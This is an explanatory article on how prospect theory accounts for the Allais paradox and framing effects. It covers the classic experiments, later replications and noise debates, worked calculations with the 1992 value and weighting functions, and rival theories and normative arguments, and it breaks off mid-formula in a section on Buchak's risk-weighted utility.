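# Prospect theory's account of the Allais paradox and framing effects

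## Expected utility theory and the choices that violate it

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes, not how they ought to choose. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in *Econometrica* in 1979 and a revised version, cumulative prospect theory, in 1992. They based it on short questionnaire problems to which most respondents gave answers that expected utility theory, the standard theory of the time, rules out. In the best known of these, the Allais paradox, people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but switch to the gamble when the same component is removed from both options. In others, the framing effects, people switch when the question is reworded.

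### The standard theory

A prospect is a gamble described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, such as a 25% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Under expected utility theory each outcome x has a utility u(x) for the person choosing, and a prospect is worth the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Daniel Bernoulli proposed expected utility in 1738, and in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the formula from a few axioms about preference. The utility function u can take many shapes, so someone for whom a second million adds less than the first will turn down many favourable gambles and still fit the theory. Preferring the safe option in one choice is therefore no evidence against it. A pair of choices violates the theory when no single function u could produce both.

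Independence is the axiom that a component shared by two options should not affect which of them a person prefers. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call it cancellation. In their example, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer "A if it rains tomorrow" to "B if it rains tomorrow", because both pay nothing if it doesn't rain. A second principle, invariance, is that two descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same choice. Theorists seldom list invariance as an axiom, but they assume it whenever they write a prospect as a list of outcomes and probabilities, which leaves out how the prospect was worded.

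Expected utility theory began as a normative theory of how a rational person would choose. Economists then also used it as a descriptive theory of how people actually choose. They had respectable reasons: people are usually good at pursuing their goals, competition weeds out those who are not, and the axioms are attractive enough that one might expect people to follow them.

### The Allais choices

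The French economist Maurice Allais published his challenge in 1953 as a thought experiment in francs. In the dollar version that later experimenters adopted, a person chooses between

- $1 million for certain, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing;

and then between

- an 11% chance of $1 million, and
- a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people choose the certain $1 million, then choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. With u(0) = 0, the first choice means u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m), which simplifies to 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m). The second choice means the reverse, 0.10u(5m) > 0.11u(1m).

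Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper has a version with smaller sums, in Israeli pounds. In their Problem 1, 82% of respondents preferred 2,400 for sure to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In Problem 2, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The structure is easier to see if one imagines drawing a ticket numbered 1 to 100:

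| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, sure gain | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 82% |
| Problem 1, gamble | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 | 18% |
| Problem 2, 34% chance | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 17% |
| Problem 2, 33% chance | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 83% |

Within each problem the last 66 tickets pay the same whichever option one picks. Strike them out and the two problems become identical. In symbols, the majority choice in Problem 1 gives

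u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), so 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500),

while the majority choice in Problem 2 gives 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400). No utility function satisfies both inequalities, however cautious or greedy its owner.

Kahneman and Tversky reported that 61% of respondents made both majority choices. That figure seems too low, because if 82% and 83% of the same people made the respective majority choices, at least 65% must have made both. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, found the same problem when they tried to reconstruct the individual answers, and suspected rounding or a reporting error. Whether the share was 61% or at least 65%, most respondents violated expected utility theory.

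Allais had a second example, now called the common-ratio effect. In Kahneman and Tversky's Problem 3, 80% preferred 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000. In Problem 4, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Problem 4 divides both winning probabilities in Problem 3 by four, which cannot change which option is better under expected utility theory. The majority preference in Problem 3 requires u(3,000)/u(4,000) to be above 0.8, and the one in Problem 4 requires it to be below 0.8.

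### Choices that turn on wording

While the Allais choices violate independence, framing effects violate invariance. Tversky and Kahneman gave the standard example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although the two groups faced the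 same decision, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman also saw the reversal in university faculty and physicians.

The 1979 paper already contained a version with money. In Problem 11, 70 people imagined that they had been given 1,000 in addition to what they owned, and chose between a further 500 for sure and a 50% chance of a further 1,000. In Problem 12, 68 other people imagined that they had been given 2,000, and chose between losing 500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between being 1,500 richer for sure and having an equal chance of being 1,000 or 2,000 richer. In the first group, 84% took the sure amount, while 69% of the second group took the gamble. Participants evidently ignored the bonus when they chose.

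Tversky and Kahneman (1986) describe a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer, with the same statistics expressed as either survival or mortality rates. Surgery carried a 10% risk of death around the operation, and radiation carried none. Among those who read survival rates, 18% favoured radiation, compared with 44% of those who read mortality rates. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to this framing effect than patients.

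These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show individuals contradicting themselves. Another problem from 1981 tested individuals by asking each of 150 respondents to make two decisions together. Choosing between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, 84% took the $240. Choosing between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, 87% took the risk. The two popular answers combine into a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular answers combine into a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. Yet 73% of respondents chose the worse combination. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 people the combinations already added up, all 86 chose the better one.

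A two-stage game in the same paper shows that wording affects the common-ratio choices. One participant in ten, selected at random, played for real money. When one group was offered $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45, 78% chose the $30. When a second group was offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the chance of $30. A third group was offered a game with a 75% chance of ending immediately with nothing. Players who got past that stage would receive either $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45, depending on which they had chosen beforehand. The overall probabilities were the same as in the second group's choice, but 74% chose the $30, almost as many as when it was certain. Whether the reversal appears therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter multiplies the probabilities for people or presents them in stages.

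### How often the patterns appear

Results across the literature also depend on how the choices are presented. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reanalysed individual choices from 81 experiments on the Allais problem, taken from 29 articles. In 38 experiments, the usual pattern of choosing the sure gain and then the riskier gamble was significantly more common than the reverse. In 27 there was no systematic difference. In the other 16, more people showed the reverse pattern, choosing the gamble over the sure gain and then the safer option when no sure gain was on offer.

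Several design choices make the Allais pattern more likely:

- large sums of money, which in practice nearly always means hypothetical ones;
- options laid out as plain lists of outcomes and probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies;
- a middle prize close to the top prize, like 2,400 and 2,500.

The way the gambles are presented makes a large difference. In an experiment by the economist John Conlisk with Allais's original millions, 44% of subjects showed the Allais pattern and 7% the mirror image. When he broke the same gambles into three steps, the figures were 11% and 17%. It is harder to tell whether hypothetical payment matters apart from the size of the stakes. The Allais pattern is about three times as common as its mirror image with hypothetical money, but slightly less common with real money. However, hardly anyone can afford to run the experiment with real millions,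 so large stakes are usually hypothetical. In regressions by Blavatskyy and colleagues, the separate effect of hypothetical payment is no longer significant once they account for similarities among results from the same article.

The reversed pattern has a different source. Allais's riskier option moves 11 points of probability away from the $1 million, giving 10 to the $5 million and 1 to nothing. Because of this uneven split, the chances of winning in the later choice are 10% and 11%, which look practically the same. When experimenters divide the probability about evenly between the top prize and nothing, the reversed pattern tends to be more common than the Allais pattern. In one such design, with real prizes of up to about $23, 56% of subjects showed the reversed pattern and 3% the Allais pattern. The economists' word for the paradox, "fragile", seems fair for the claim that people in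 general lean toward the Allais pattern, but less fair to Allais, who needed only one pair of problems on which many people contradict the theory.

The common-ratio pattern appears more consistently across experiments. The same three economists later gathered 143 designs from 39 articles and found the standard pattern in 85, no systematic effect in 43 and the reverse pattern in 15.

*Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) reports a retest of 17 of the original 20 problems from 1979 with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The researchers updated the currencies and had everyone answer every problem. They replicated 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts between items that Kahneman and Tversky had used to support their theory. Within individual countries, 81% of the effects were significant in the original direction, though 77% were smaller than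 in 1979. Item 4 failed to replicate in the pooled data. It appears from its order to be Kahneman and Tversky's Problem 4, the choice between a 25% and a 20% chance of winning. Responses split 51 to 49, whereas 65% had chosen the riskier 20% chance in 1979. If this is the same problem, people still shifted away from the safer option, but without a clear majority choosing the riskier one.

The disease problem has replicated well, though again with some shrinkage. Klein and colleagues included gain-versus-loss framing among the 13 effects that 36 research teams retested in the Many Labs project, published in 2014. The effect replicated but was distinctly smaller than in the original. The psychologist David Mandel had objected that the result is a linguistic artefact, because people can hear "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson tested this by rerunning the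 problem in *Exactly* (2013), a post on their blog Data Colada, and found the effect robust to the precise wording. FORRT's entry on *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, in an online atlas of replications, lists four successful replications of the 1981 paper. Not all of them concern the disease problem, but Otterbring and colleagues (2021) replicated it with both real and invented diseases.

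### Preference or noise?

All these counts treat each answer as a sign of what the person prefers. But people often answer differently when asked the same question twice, and random error alone can produce the common-ratio pattern.

Suppose a woman obeys expected utility theory and prefers 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but sometimes picks the option she likes less by mistake. Cutting all the winning probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so if her errors of judgement stay the same size, she will pick the wrong option much more often. If the errors are normally distributed, someone who picks the sure 3,000 in 84% of choices would pick a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000 only about 60% of the time. In a large group of such people, with independent errors in each choice, about 34% would pick the sure 3,000 and then the 20%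 chance of 4,000, while about 10% would pick the 80% chance of 4,000 and then the 25% chance of 3,000. An experimenter would report a common-ratio effect even though everyone's preferences obeyed the theory.

McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking participants to name two sums. The first, received for certain, had to be as good as an 80% chance of 4,000. The second, received with probability 25%, had to be as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility theory the two sums should be the same, because the second comparison multiplies both probabilities in the first by a quarter, and this common factor cancels. A person with a genuine common-ratio preference would name a higher sum in the second case. Across 900 online participants,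 the researchers found no systematic tendency to do so, although individuals differed a great deal. They also gave the same participants ordinary paired choices and showed that noise could produce the usual effect in people who lacked the preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the pricing test is also biased. Converting a noisy utility into a sum of money magnifies errors more in one direction than in the other unless the person is exactly risk neutral. They prove that, under assumptions McGranaghan and colleagues used against paired choices, people who obey expected utility theory could give almost any pair of average prices. Counting how often one price exceeds the other is a better test, but it requires the errors in the two answers to meet a fairly strong symmetry condition. They also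 question the explanation of the noise. If what varies from moment to moment is how much a person likes 3,000 or 4,000, then cutting the chances of winning to a quarter shrinks the noise in proportion to the utilities, and choice frequencies should not change.

They instead count a violation only when the majority switches, with more than half choosing the sure gain but less than half choosing its scaled-down version. The choices of the woman in the example would not count as a violation, because error can move them towards 50% but not past it. By this stricter standard, 41% of the 143 published designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, both figures are 10%.

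Errors alone can still move the majority of a mixed population from the safer option to the riskier one. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the safer option and 40% always prefer the riskier one. If the risk-takers toss a coin in Problem 3, the cautious toss a coin in Problem 4, and nobody else errs, then 80% choose the sure 3,000 but only 30% choose the 25% chance of 3,000. That is a bigger swing than Kahneman and Tversky observed. However, the errors needed are contrived, and allowing for them leaves almost nothing that could count against expected utility theory. Echenique and Tserenjigmid ran 10,000 simulations of choices by people who follow prospect theory. Only 3 counted as violations of expected utility theory under the permissive standard, which allows for such errors, compared with 9,727 under the majority standard.

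Part of the disagreement is over which prizes and probabilities to test. Even someone who follows prospect theory reverses only when the two options are close in value. In another of their simulations, 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, about one in ten, produced a reversal. Earlier experimenters had mostly tested combinations in this narrow range, while McGranaghan and colleagues sampled more widely. A wide sample can therefore show few reversals even if they are common within that range.

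More direct evidence comes from asking the same people repeatedly. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, accept that noise could explain the older data. They had 115 students in Zurich make each choice 11 times, for real money, and timed every answer. People decide faster when they clearly prefer one option, so the researchers credited a student with a preference only if, for every cutoff on response time, she had chosen that option within the cutoff at least as often as the other. When this condition holds, every model in a wide class that fits her data implies that she prefers that option, whatever the model's utility function or pattern of error. The test identified a preference in about nine cases out of ten.

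On the three common-ratio pairs, between 52% and 65% of the students whose preferences could be determined preferred the gamble when neither option was certain, but only 9% to 14% preferred it when the alternative was a sure gain. The kind of noise McGranaghan and colleagues describe cannot account for that gap. The effect was weaker on the Allais pairs. The share preferring the gamble rose from 37% to 52% on one pair and from 34% to 53% on another, but barely differed on the last (33% and 31%).

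## How prospect theory explains the choices

Prospect theory splits a choice into two stages. People first form a picture of the options, which Kahneman and Tversky called editing in 1979 and framing in 1992, and then evaluate the options as pictured. Rewording a problem changes how people picture the options. The Allais choices arise mostly during evaluation, because people give extra weight to certainty.

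### Editing and evaluation

During editing, a person settles on a reference point, the outcome they treat as neutral, which determines which outcomes count as gains and which as losses. People also simplify the problem, and may drop a component that both options share, round off small differences, or discard an option that is plainly worse than another. How they edit depends on how the problem is presented, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, concede that there is no formal theory of this process. Anyone applying prospect theory has to supply the reference point before calculating anything.

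Evaluation uses two functions. The value function v takes the place of utility, but it applies to gains and losses rather than to total wealth. With the 1992 estimates it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses.

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar gained or lost from the reference point counts for less than the one before. This diminishing sensitivity makes people cautious with gains but leads them to take risks with losses, since losing a second $100 hurts less than losing the first. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

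The weighting function w replaces a stated probability p by a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The estimate of γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains this gives:

| Stated probability | 1% | 10% | 33% | 34% | 66% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision weight | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.334 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.912 | 1 |

The probability weighting curve is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Going from 99% to certainty adds 0.088 to the weight, while 33% to 34% adds only 0.005. People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, puts the switch at a probability of about one third.

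All these numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. Their answers were noisy. When a gamble was repeated in a later session, its two cash values had an average correlation of 0.55. The overall pattern was more reliable. When the probability was 50% or more, all 25 students mostly avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses, and 22 of them also tended to do the opposite when the probability was 10% or less.

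### Deriving the Allais choices

In the 1979 version, each outcome's value is multiplied by the weight of its own probability. The majority choice in Problem 1, the sure 2,400, then means

v(2,400) > w(0.66)v(2,400) + w(0.33)v(2,500), so [1 − w(0.66)]v(2,400) > w(0.33)v(2,500).

The majority choice in Problem 2 means w(0.33)v(2,500) > w(0.34)v(2,400). This inequality and the one from Problem 1 can both hold only if 1 − w(0.66) > w(0.34), that is, if the weights of 0.66 and 0.34 sum to less than 1. Under expected utility theory they sum to 1. With the 1992 estimates they sum to 0.848, which allows both choices.

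The 1979 rule can rank a worse prospect above a better one, though. Small probabilities carry extra weight, so splitting one of them increases the total weight. Suppose someone replaces a 10% chance of $100 with a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99. The new prospect is worse, but each 5% chance has a weight of 0.132, so the two together have 0.263, compared with 0.186 for the single 10% chance, and the rule ranks the new prospect higher. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky patched this by assuming that people notice and reject such dominated options during editing.

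Cumulative prospect theory solves this problem with a method the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. It calculates the weight of a gain by applying w to the probability of doing at least that well, then subtracting w of the probability of doing strictly better. For losses, it uses the probabilities of doing at least that badly and strictly worse. The better prize gets w(0.05) and the $99 prize gets w(0.10) − w(0.05), so together they get w(0.10), the same as the single prize did.

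Under this rule the choice of the sure 2,400 means

v(2,400) > w(0.33)v(2,500) + [w(0.99) − w(0.33)]v(2,400).

Combining this with the choice in Problem 2 gives a new condition:

1 − w(0.99) > w(0.34) − w(0.33)

For the theory to explain both choices, the last step to certainty must add more decision weight than the step from 33% to 34%. It does, adding 0.088 compared with 0.005. In terms of the numbered tickets, the gamble pays nothing on ticket 34 in both problems. In Problem 1 this removes certainty, while in Problem 2 it only reduces the chance of winning from 34% to 33%, a step in the flat part of the curve.

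To put values on the options, set v(2,500) to 1, which makes v(2,400) equal to 0.96^0.88, or about 0.965. The gamble in Problem 1 is then worth 0.3342 + 0.5774 × 0.9647, or about 0.891. The other rows of this table follow in the same way, with the top prize in each problem given a value of 1:

| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1: 2,400 for sure, or the gamble | 0.965 | 0.891 |
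| Problem 2: 34% chance of 2,400, or 33% of 2,500 | 0.327 | 0.334 |
| Problem 3: 3,000 for sure, or 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.776 | 0.607 |
| Problem 4: 25% chance of 3,000, or 20% of 4,000 | 0.226 | 0.261 |
| Allais: $1 million for sure, or the gamble | 0.243 | 0.362 |
| Allais: 11% chance of $1 million, or 10% of $5 million | 0.047 | 0.186 |

The estimates reproduce both of Kahneman and Tversky's reversals. The margin in Problem 2 is only 0.007, which seems small for a choice that 83% of respondents made. Editing may have contributed to this majority, since anyone who treats 33% and 34% as the same chance will take the larger prize.

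The estimated parameters do not reproduce Allais's own paradox. In both of his problems, the calculation favours the gamble on $5 million by a wide margin. This happens because the value function is too straight, making $5 million worth about four times as much as $1 million. The weighting function still gives the step from 99% to 100% more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. With the same weights, the calculation would favour the certain million only if the value function's exponent fell below about 0.24, which would make $5 million worth less than one and a half times as much as $1 million. But someone with that exponent would pay about two cents for a 5% chance of $100, which the median student valued at $14.

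Neilson and Stowe (2002), in *A Further Examination of Cumulative Prospect Theory Parameterizations*, found that this conflict is general, since none of the fitted versions they examined could account for both gambling on unlikely gains and the Allais choices. The students' gambles never exceeded $400, and a curve fitted to hundreds of dollars probably need not hold for millions. If so, the theory shows how the original Allais choices are possible, but its standard estimates do not predict them.

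### The disease problem

The two wordings of the disease problem suggest different reference points. "200 people will be saved" suggests a reference point of 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "400 people will die" suggests a reference point of no deaths, so every death is a loss. Applying estimates from choices about money to a choice about lives is questionable, but it shows how the reversal works.

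In the gain version, if saving all 600 people has a value of 1, saving 200 for sure has a value of (1/3)^0.88, or 0.380. This is higher than the value of a one-third chance of saving everyone, which is w(1/3), or 0.336, so the certain programme is preferred. In the loss version, if losing all 600 people counts as a loss of 1, the certain loss of 400 counts as (2/3)^0.88, or 0.700. A two-thirds chance of losing everyone counts as 0.564, so the gamble is the smaller loss.

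Removing one function at a time shows how much each contributes. With undistorted probabilities, diminishing sensitivity alone produces both majority choices. The sure gain is worth 0.380 and the gamble 0.333, while the sure loss counts as 0.700 and the gamble as 0.667. With a linear value function, the weights alone would still favour the gamble for losses, since the sure loss counts as 0.667 and the gamble as 0.564. The weights have almost no effect for gains, because one third is close to the point where the weight equals the true probability.

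Problems 11 and 12, in which people received a bonus before choosing, work the same way. When the options are gains, the sure 500 has a value of 0.543 and the even chance of 1,000 has a value of 0.421, so the theory predicts that people will take the sure 500. It predicts that they will gamble when the options are losses, because the sure loss of 500 then counts for 0.543 and the even chance of losing 1,000 for only 0.454. The bonus does not affect the choice because people take their position after receiving it as the reference point.

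### Where loss aversion matters

Loss aversion plays no part in the disease reversal. In the loss version, the factor of 2.25 multiplies the values of both options, so it cancels. The factor does not enter the Allais problems either, because every outcome is a gain or nothing. It would enter if someone took the sure gain as the reference point, but neither of these derivations assumes that.

Loss aversion matters when a single gamble mixes gains with losses. Tversky and Kahneman asked their students how much they would need to win to accept a gamble with an even chance of losing $100. The median answer was $202. The students also adjusted one even-chance gamble until it was as attractive as another. When the worse outcome fell from a $20 loss to a $50 loss, the better outcome had to rise by $62, from $50 to $112, to compensate. The researchers then added $70 to the three fixed amounts, so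 that no outcome was a loss. The better outcome now had to rise by only $29 to compensate for the same $30 fall. A theory based on total wealth has trouble explaining why adding $70 would cut the required increase by more than half.

Even so, refusing even bets can reflect more than loss aversion. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* explains that in the 1992 version, loss aversion is the kink in the value function at the reference point, and that differences in how people weight the probabilities of gains and losses can look like it. With the median estimates, an even chance has a weight of 0.454 for a loss and 0.421 for a gain. Together, the estimates imply that a gain of about $274 would be needed to offset a possible loss of $100. That is well above the $202 the students wanted, so combining the median for each parameter does not describe a typical student.

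### Switching certainty on and off

Editing can also determine whether certainty affects a choice. Problem 10 of the 1979 paper is an earlier version of the two-stage game with $30 and $45. The first stage is the same, but the options for players who get past it are 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. The overall chances are the same as in Problem 4, where most people chose the riskier option, but in Problem 10, 78% chose the 3,000.

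For anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the two stages, the choice is the same as Problem 4, and the 4,000 has the higher value, 0.261 to 0.226. Anyone who ignores the first stage because it is the same for both options faces Problem 3 instead, where the 3,000 has the higher value, 0.776 to 0.607. The 3,000 is no more likely overall than in Problem 4, but it looks certain to someone who considers only the second stage.

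If people also ignored the shared 66 tickets in Problem 1, they would obey independence and the Allais choices would disappear. Prospect theory can explain both sets of choices only if people drop the shared part of Problem 10 but keep the shared part of Problem 1. The layout gives them a reason to do this, since the two-stage game presents the shared part separately while Problem 1 mixes it into a list. Consistent with this, Conlisk's three-step version of the Allais problem made the usual pattern much rarer. But without a formal theory of editing, prospect theory accommodates such results more easily than it predicts them.

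### Rival explanations

Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, explains the Allais choices by comparing what a person gets with what the other option would have paid. This explanation relies on treating the two options as separate draws. Tversky and Kahneman tested it on 156 money managers by tying both options to the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. One option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second problem was the same, except that neither option paid anything if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points. Since the same events settled both options, regret theory rules out switching from one option to the other between the problems, but 53% of the managers chose the $25,000 option in the first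 problem and the chance of $75,000 in the second.

Another possible explanation is that people are avoiding zero rather than seeking certainty. In the standard problems, both motives favor the sure gain, because it is the only option that cannot pay nothing. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020), in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?*, separated the motives by giving 96 people six choices between a safer and a riskier option. The safer option had an 11% chance of $8. The riskier one had a 10% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the remaining 89% of cases, both options paid the same amount, which varied from $0 to $20 across the six choices. Someone drawn only to certainty would choose the safer option only when this shared amount was $8. Someone avoiding zero would choose it every time except when the shared amount was zero. No participant showed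 the certainty pattern, while 14% showed the zero-avoidance pattern and 52% fitted expected utility theory.

This counts against a simple preference for certainty, but not against cumulative prospect theory. With the 1992 estimates, the theory favours the safer option at all five positive shared amounts and the riskier one at zero, which is the zero pattern. The riskier option gives up the last step from 99% to 100%, which the theory weights heavily whether or not the other prizes are equal. The follow-up experiments are harder for the theory to explain. Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues replaced the zero outcome with $1 in one test and the zero shared amount with $1 in another, and concluded that people were responding to zero itself and not merely to a small prize. The standard estimates, however, predict the same pattern after either change.

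*On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2020) challenged the 1992 revision of prospect theory. Participants considered gambles with three prizes, such as $34, $24 and $18. The experimenters raised the $24 prize by $5 and asked what cut in the $18 prize would cancel out the benefit. The size of the cut shows how much weight people give the $24 prize relative to the $18 prize. They then varied the remaining prize, $34 in this example, from above $24 to below it. This makes the $24 prize the highest instead of the second highest without changing any probabilities, so under cumulative prospect theory its weight should jump. Standard estimates imply a difference of 22% to 46% in the cut. The observed differences were no more than about 3%, although the same people responded to changes in probability in the usual distorted way.

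The 1979 rule did no better. It predicts that splitting one prize into two nearly equal ones will make a gamble more attractive, but when Bernheim and Sprenger did this, people valued the gamble less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with many outcomes because they are harder to understand. Certainty would then appeal to people because a prospect with only one outcome is the simplest to understand.

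Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, replied that the experiment had measured heuristics rather than preferences. People might, for instance, have ignored the third prize because it was the same on both sides. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, therefore ran seven new conditions. They trained participants in the probabilities, multiplied the prizes by up to 16, reduced the number of decisions and added questions in which no prize was the same on both sides. The pooled differences were again about 1% to 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one condition with real payment and larger changes in the prizes, the cut shifted by about 15%, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction.

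Wakker (2023) remained unpersuaded. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, he argues that differences of a few dollars are too small for people to think about, and that an earlier study with differences of at least €20 did find that rank matters, though not always as the theory requires. He also shows how badly weighting can go wrong without ranks, using a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of each of 99 prizes, all just above 1. Rank-free weighting, extended to this case, values the gamble at 6.9, more than six times its best prize. Wakker (2024) also disputes a further reply from Bernheim and Sprenger.

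Wakker's example is a good reason not to use rank-free weights for gambles with many outcomes, but it doesn't show that people attend to ranks. Small stakes don't fully explain the results, because they should have blurred the response to probabilities as well. The explanation of the Allais choices depends less on this dispute, since the 1979 derivation needs distorted weights but no ranks.

*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) raises a wider difficulty. The researchers tested 2,102 people online with 20 combinations of probabilities, many of them previously untested. Each combination linked three comparisons. In one example, people compared $27 for sure with a 90% chance of $35, then compared $27 for sure with a mixture that gave a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35. Finally, they compared a 10% chance of $27 with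 a 9% chance of $35. Near the classic probabilities, the researchers found the usual Allais and common-ratio preferences. Across much of the remaining range, the common-ratio preference was modest, the Allais preference was strongly reversed, and people preferred the mixture to both the sure amount and the plain gamble.

The reversal grew as the gamble's chance of winning fell, which agrees with the reversed pattern that Blavatskyy and colleagues found when experimenters split the probability evenly between the top prize and nothing. The 1992 weights instead imply that any reversal should go in Allais's direction. If half the probability is shared and the gamble splits the other half evenly, raising the probability from 75% to certainty adds 0.43 to the decision weight, while raising it from 25% to 50% adds 0.13.

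None of the leading models that McGranaghan and colleagues considered fits all the results. They propose another model, called upside potential, in which people trade off the total chance of winning anything against how much they expect to value the winnings. It accounts for the most common combination of preferences, but that combination made up only 15% of observations. They estimate that about half of the variation in people's valuations reflects real differences in preference and the rest is noise.

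## Whether the choices are mistakes

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that prospect theory's departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, quotes this line to show that they never meant it as a theory of rational choice. Kahneman and Tversky expected the anomalies to appear when people have no chance to discover that they have broken a rule they would rather obey.

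In 1986, Tversky and Kahneman ranked four principles behind expected utility theory by how compelling each is as a standard. They put invariance and dominance first and considered both essential. Dominance requires a person to choose an option that is better in one state of the world and at least as good in every other. Transitivity came next (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), and independence came last, because many theorists had already rejected it. Those theorists had weakened the normative theory to allow the Allais choices, so that one theory could still be both a standard and a description. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this cannot work for framing effects, because an accurate description has to allow them and an adequate standard has to forbid them.

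On this ranking, the Allais choices could turn out to be reasonable even if framing effects are not.

### The argument for independence

Tversky and Kahneman give the main argument for independence in two sentences. Applied to the numbered tickets of Problems 1 and 2, where tickets 35–100 pay the same under both options, it has these steps:

1. The draw will produce exactly one ticket.
2. If that ticket is one of 35–100, the person receives the same amount whichever option she chose.
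3. So those tickets give her no reason to prefer either option.
4. The reasons that the other tickets give her do not depend on what tickets 35–100 pay.
5. So the amount that tickets 35–100 pay should not affect her choice.

The argument also requires translating probabilities into tickets, because Allais stated only the overall chances. To apply independence to his gamble, one has to treat it as an 89% chance of $1 million and an 11% chance of playing a second lottery, which pays $5 million ten times out of eleven. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that this depends on a separate principle, that a gamble played in stages is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall chances. The two-stage games showed that most people do not treat the two alike.

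Allais himself objected to step 4. According to Mongin, he offered the paradox as an argument about what a rational person may prefer, and economists only later came to treat it as an experiment that refuted a description of how people choose. Allais thought a very prudent person could reasonably make both choices, since ticket 34 deprives her of a guaranteed prize only in Problem 1. A prize is certain only if every ticket pays, so anyone who values certainty has to consider tickets 35–100, even though they pay the same under both options.

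The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), turned this objection into a theory. She argues that rational people may care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its worst possible outcome. In an example from the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a cautious person may count a 20% chance of a million dollars as more than twice as valuable as a 10% chance, although the million itself is worth the same to her either way. Buchak's rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For Allais's prizes, with u(0) = 0, it gives

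value = r(chance of at least $1m) × u($1m) + r(chance of $5m) × [u($5m) − u($1m)]

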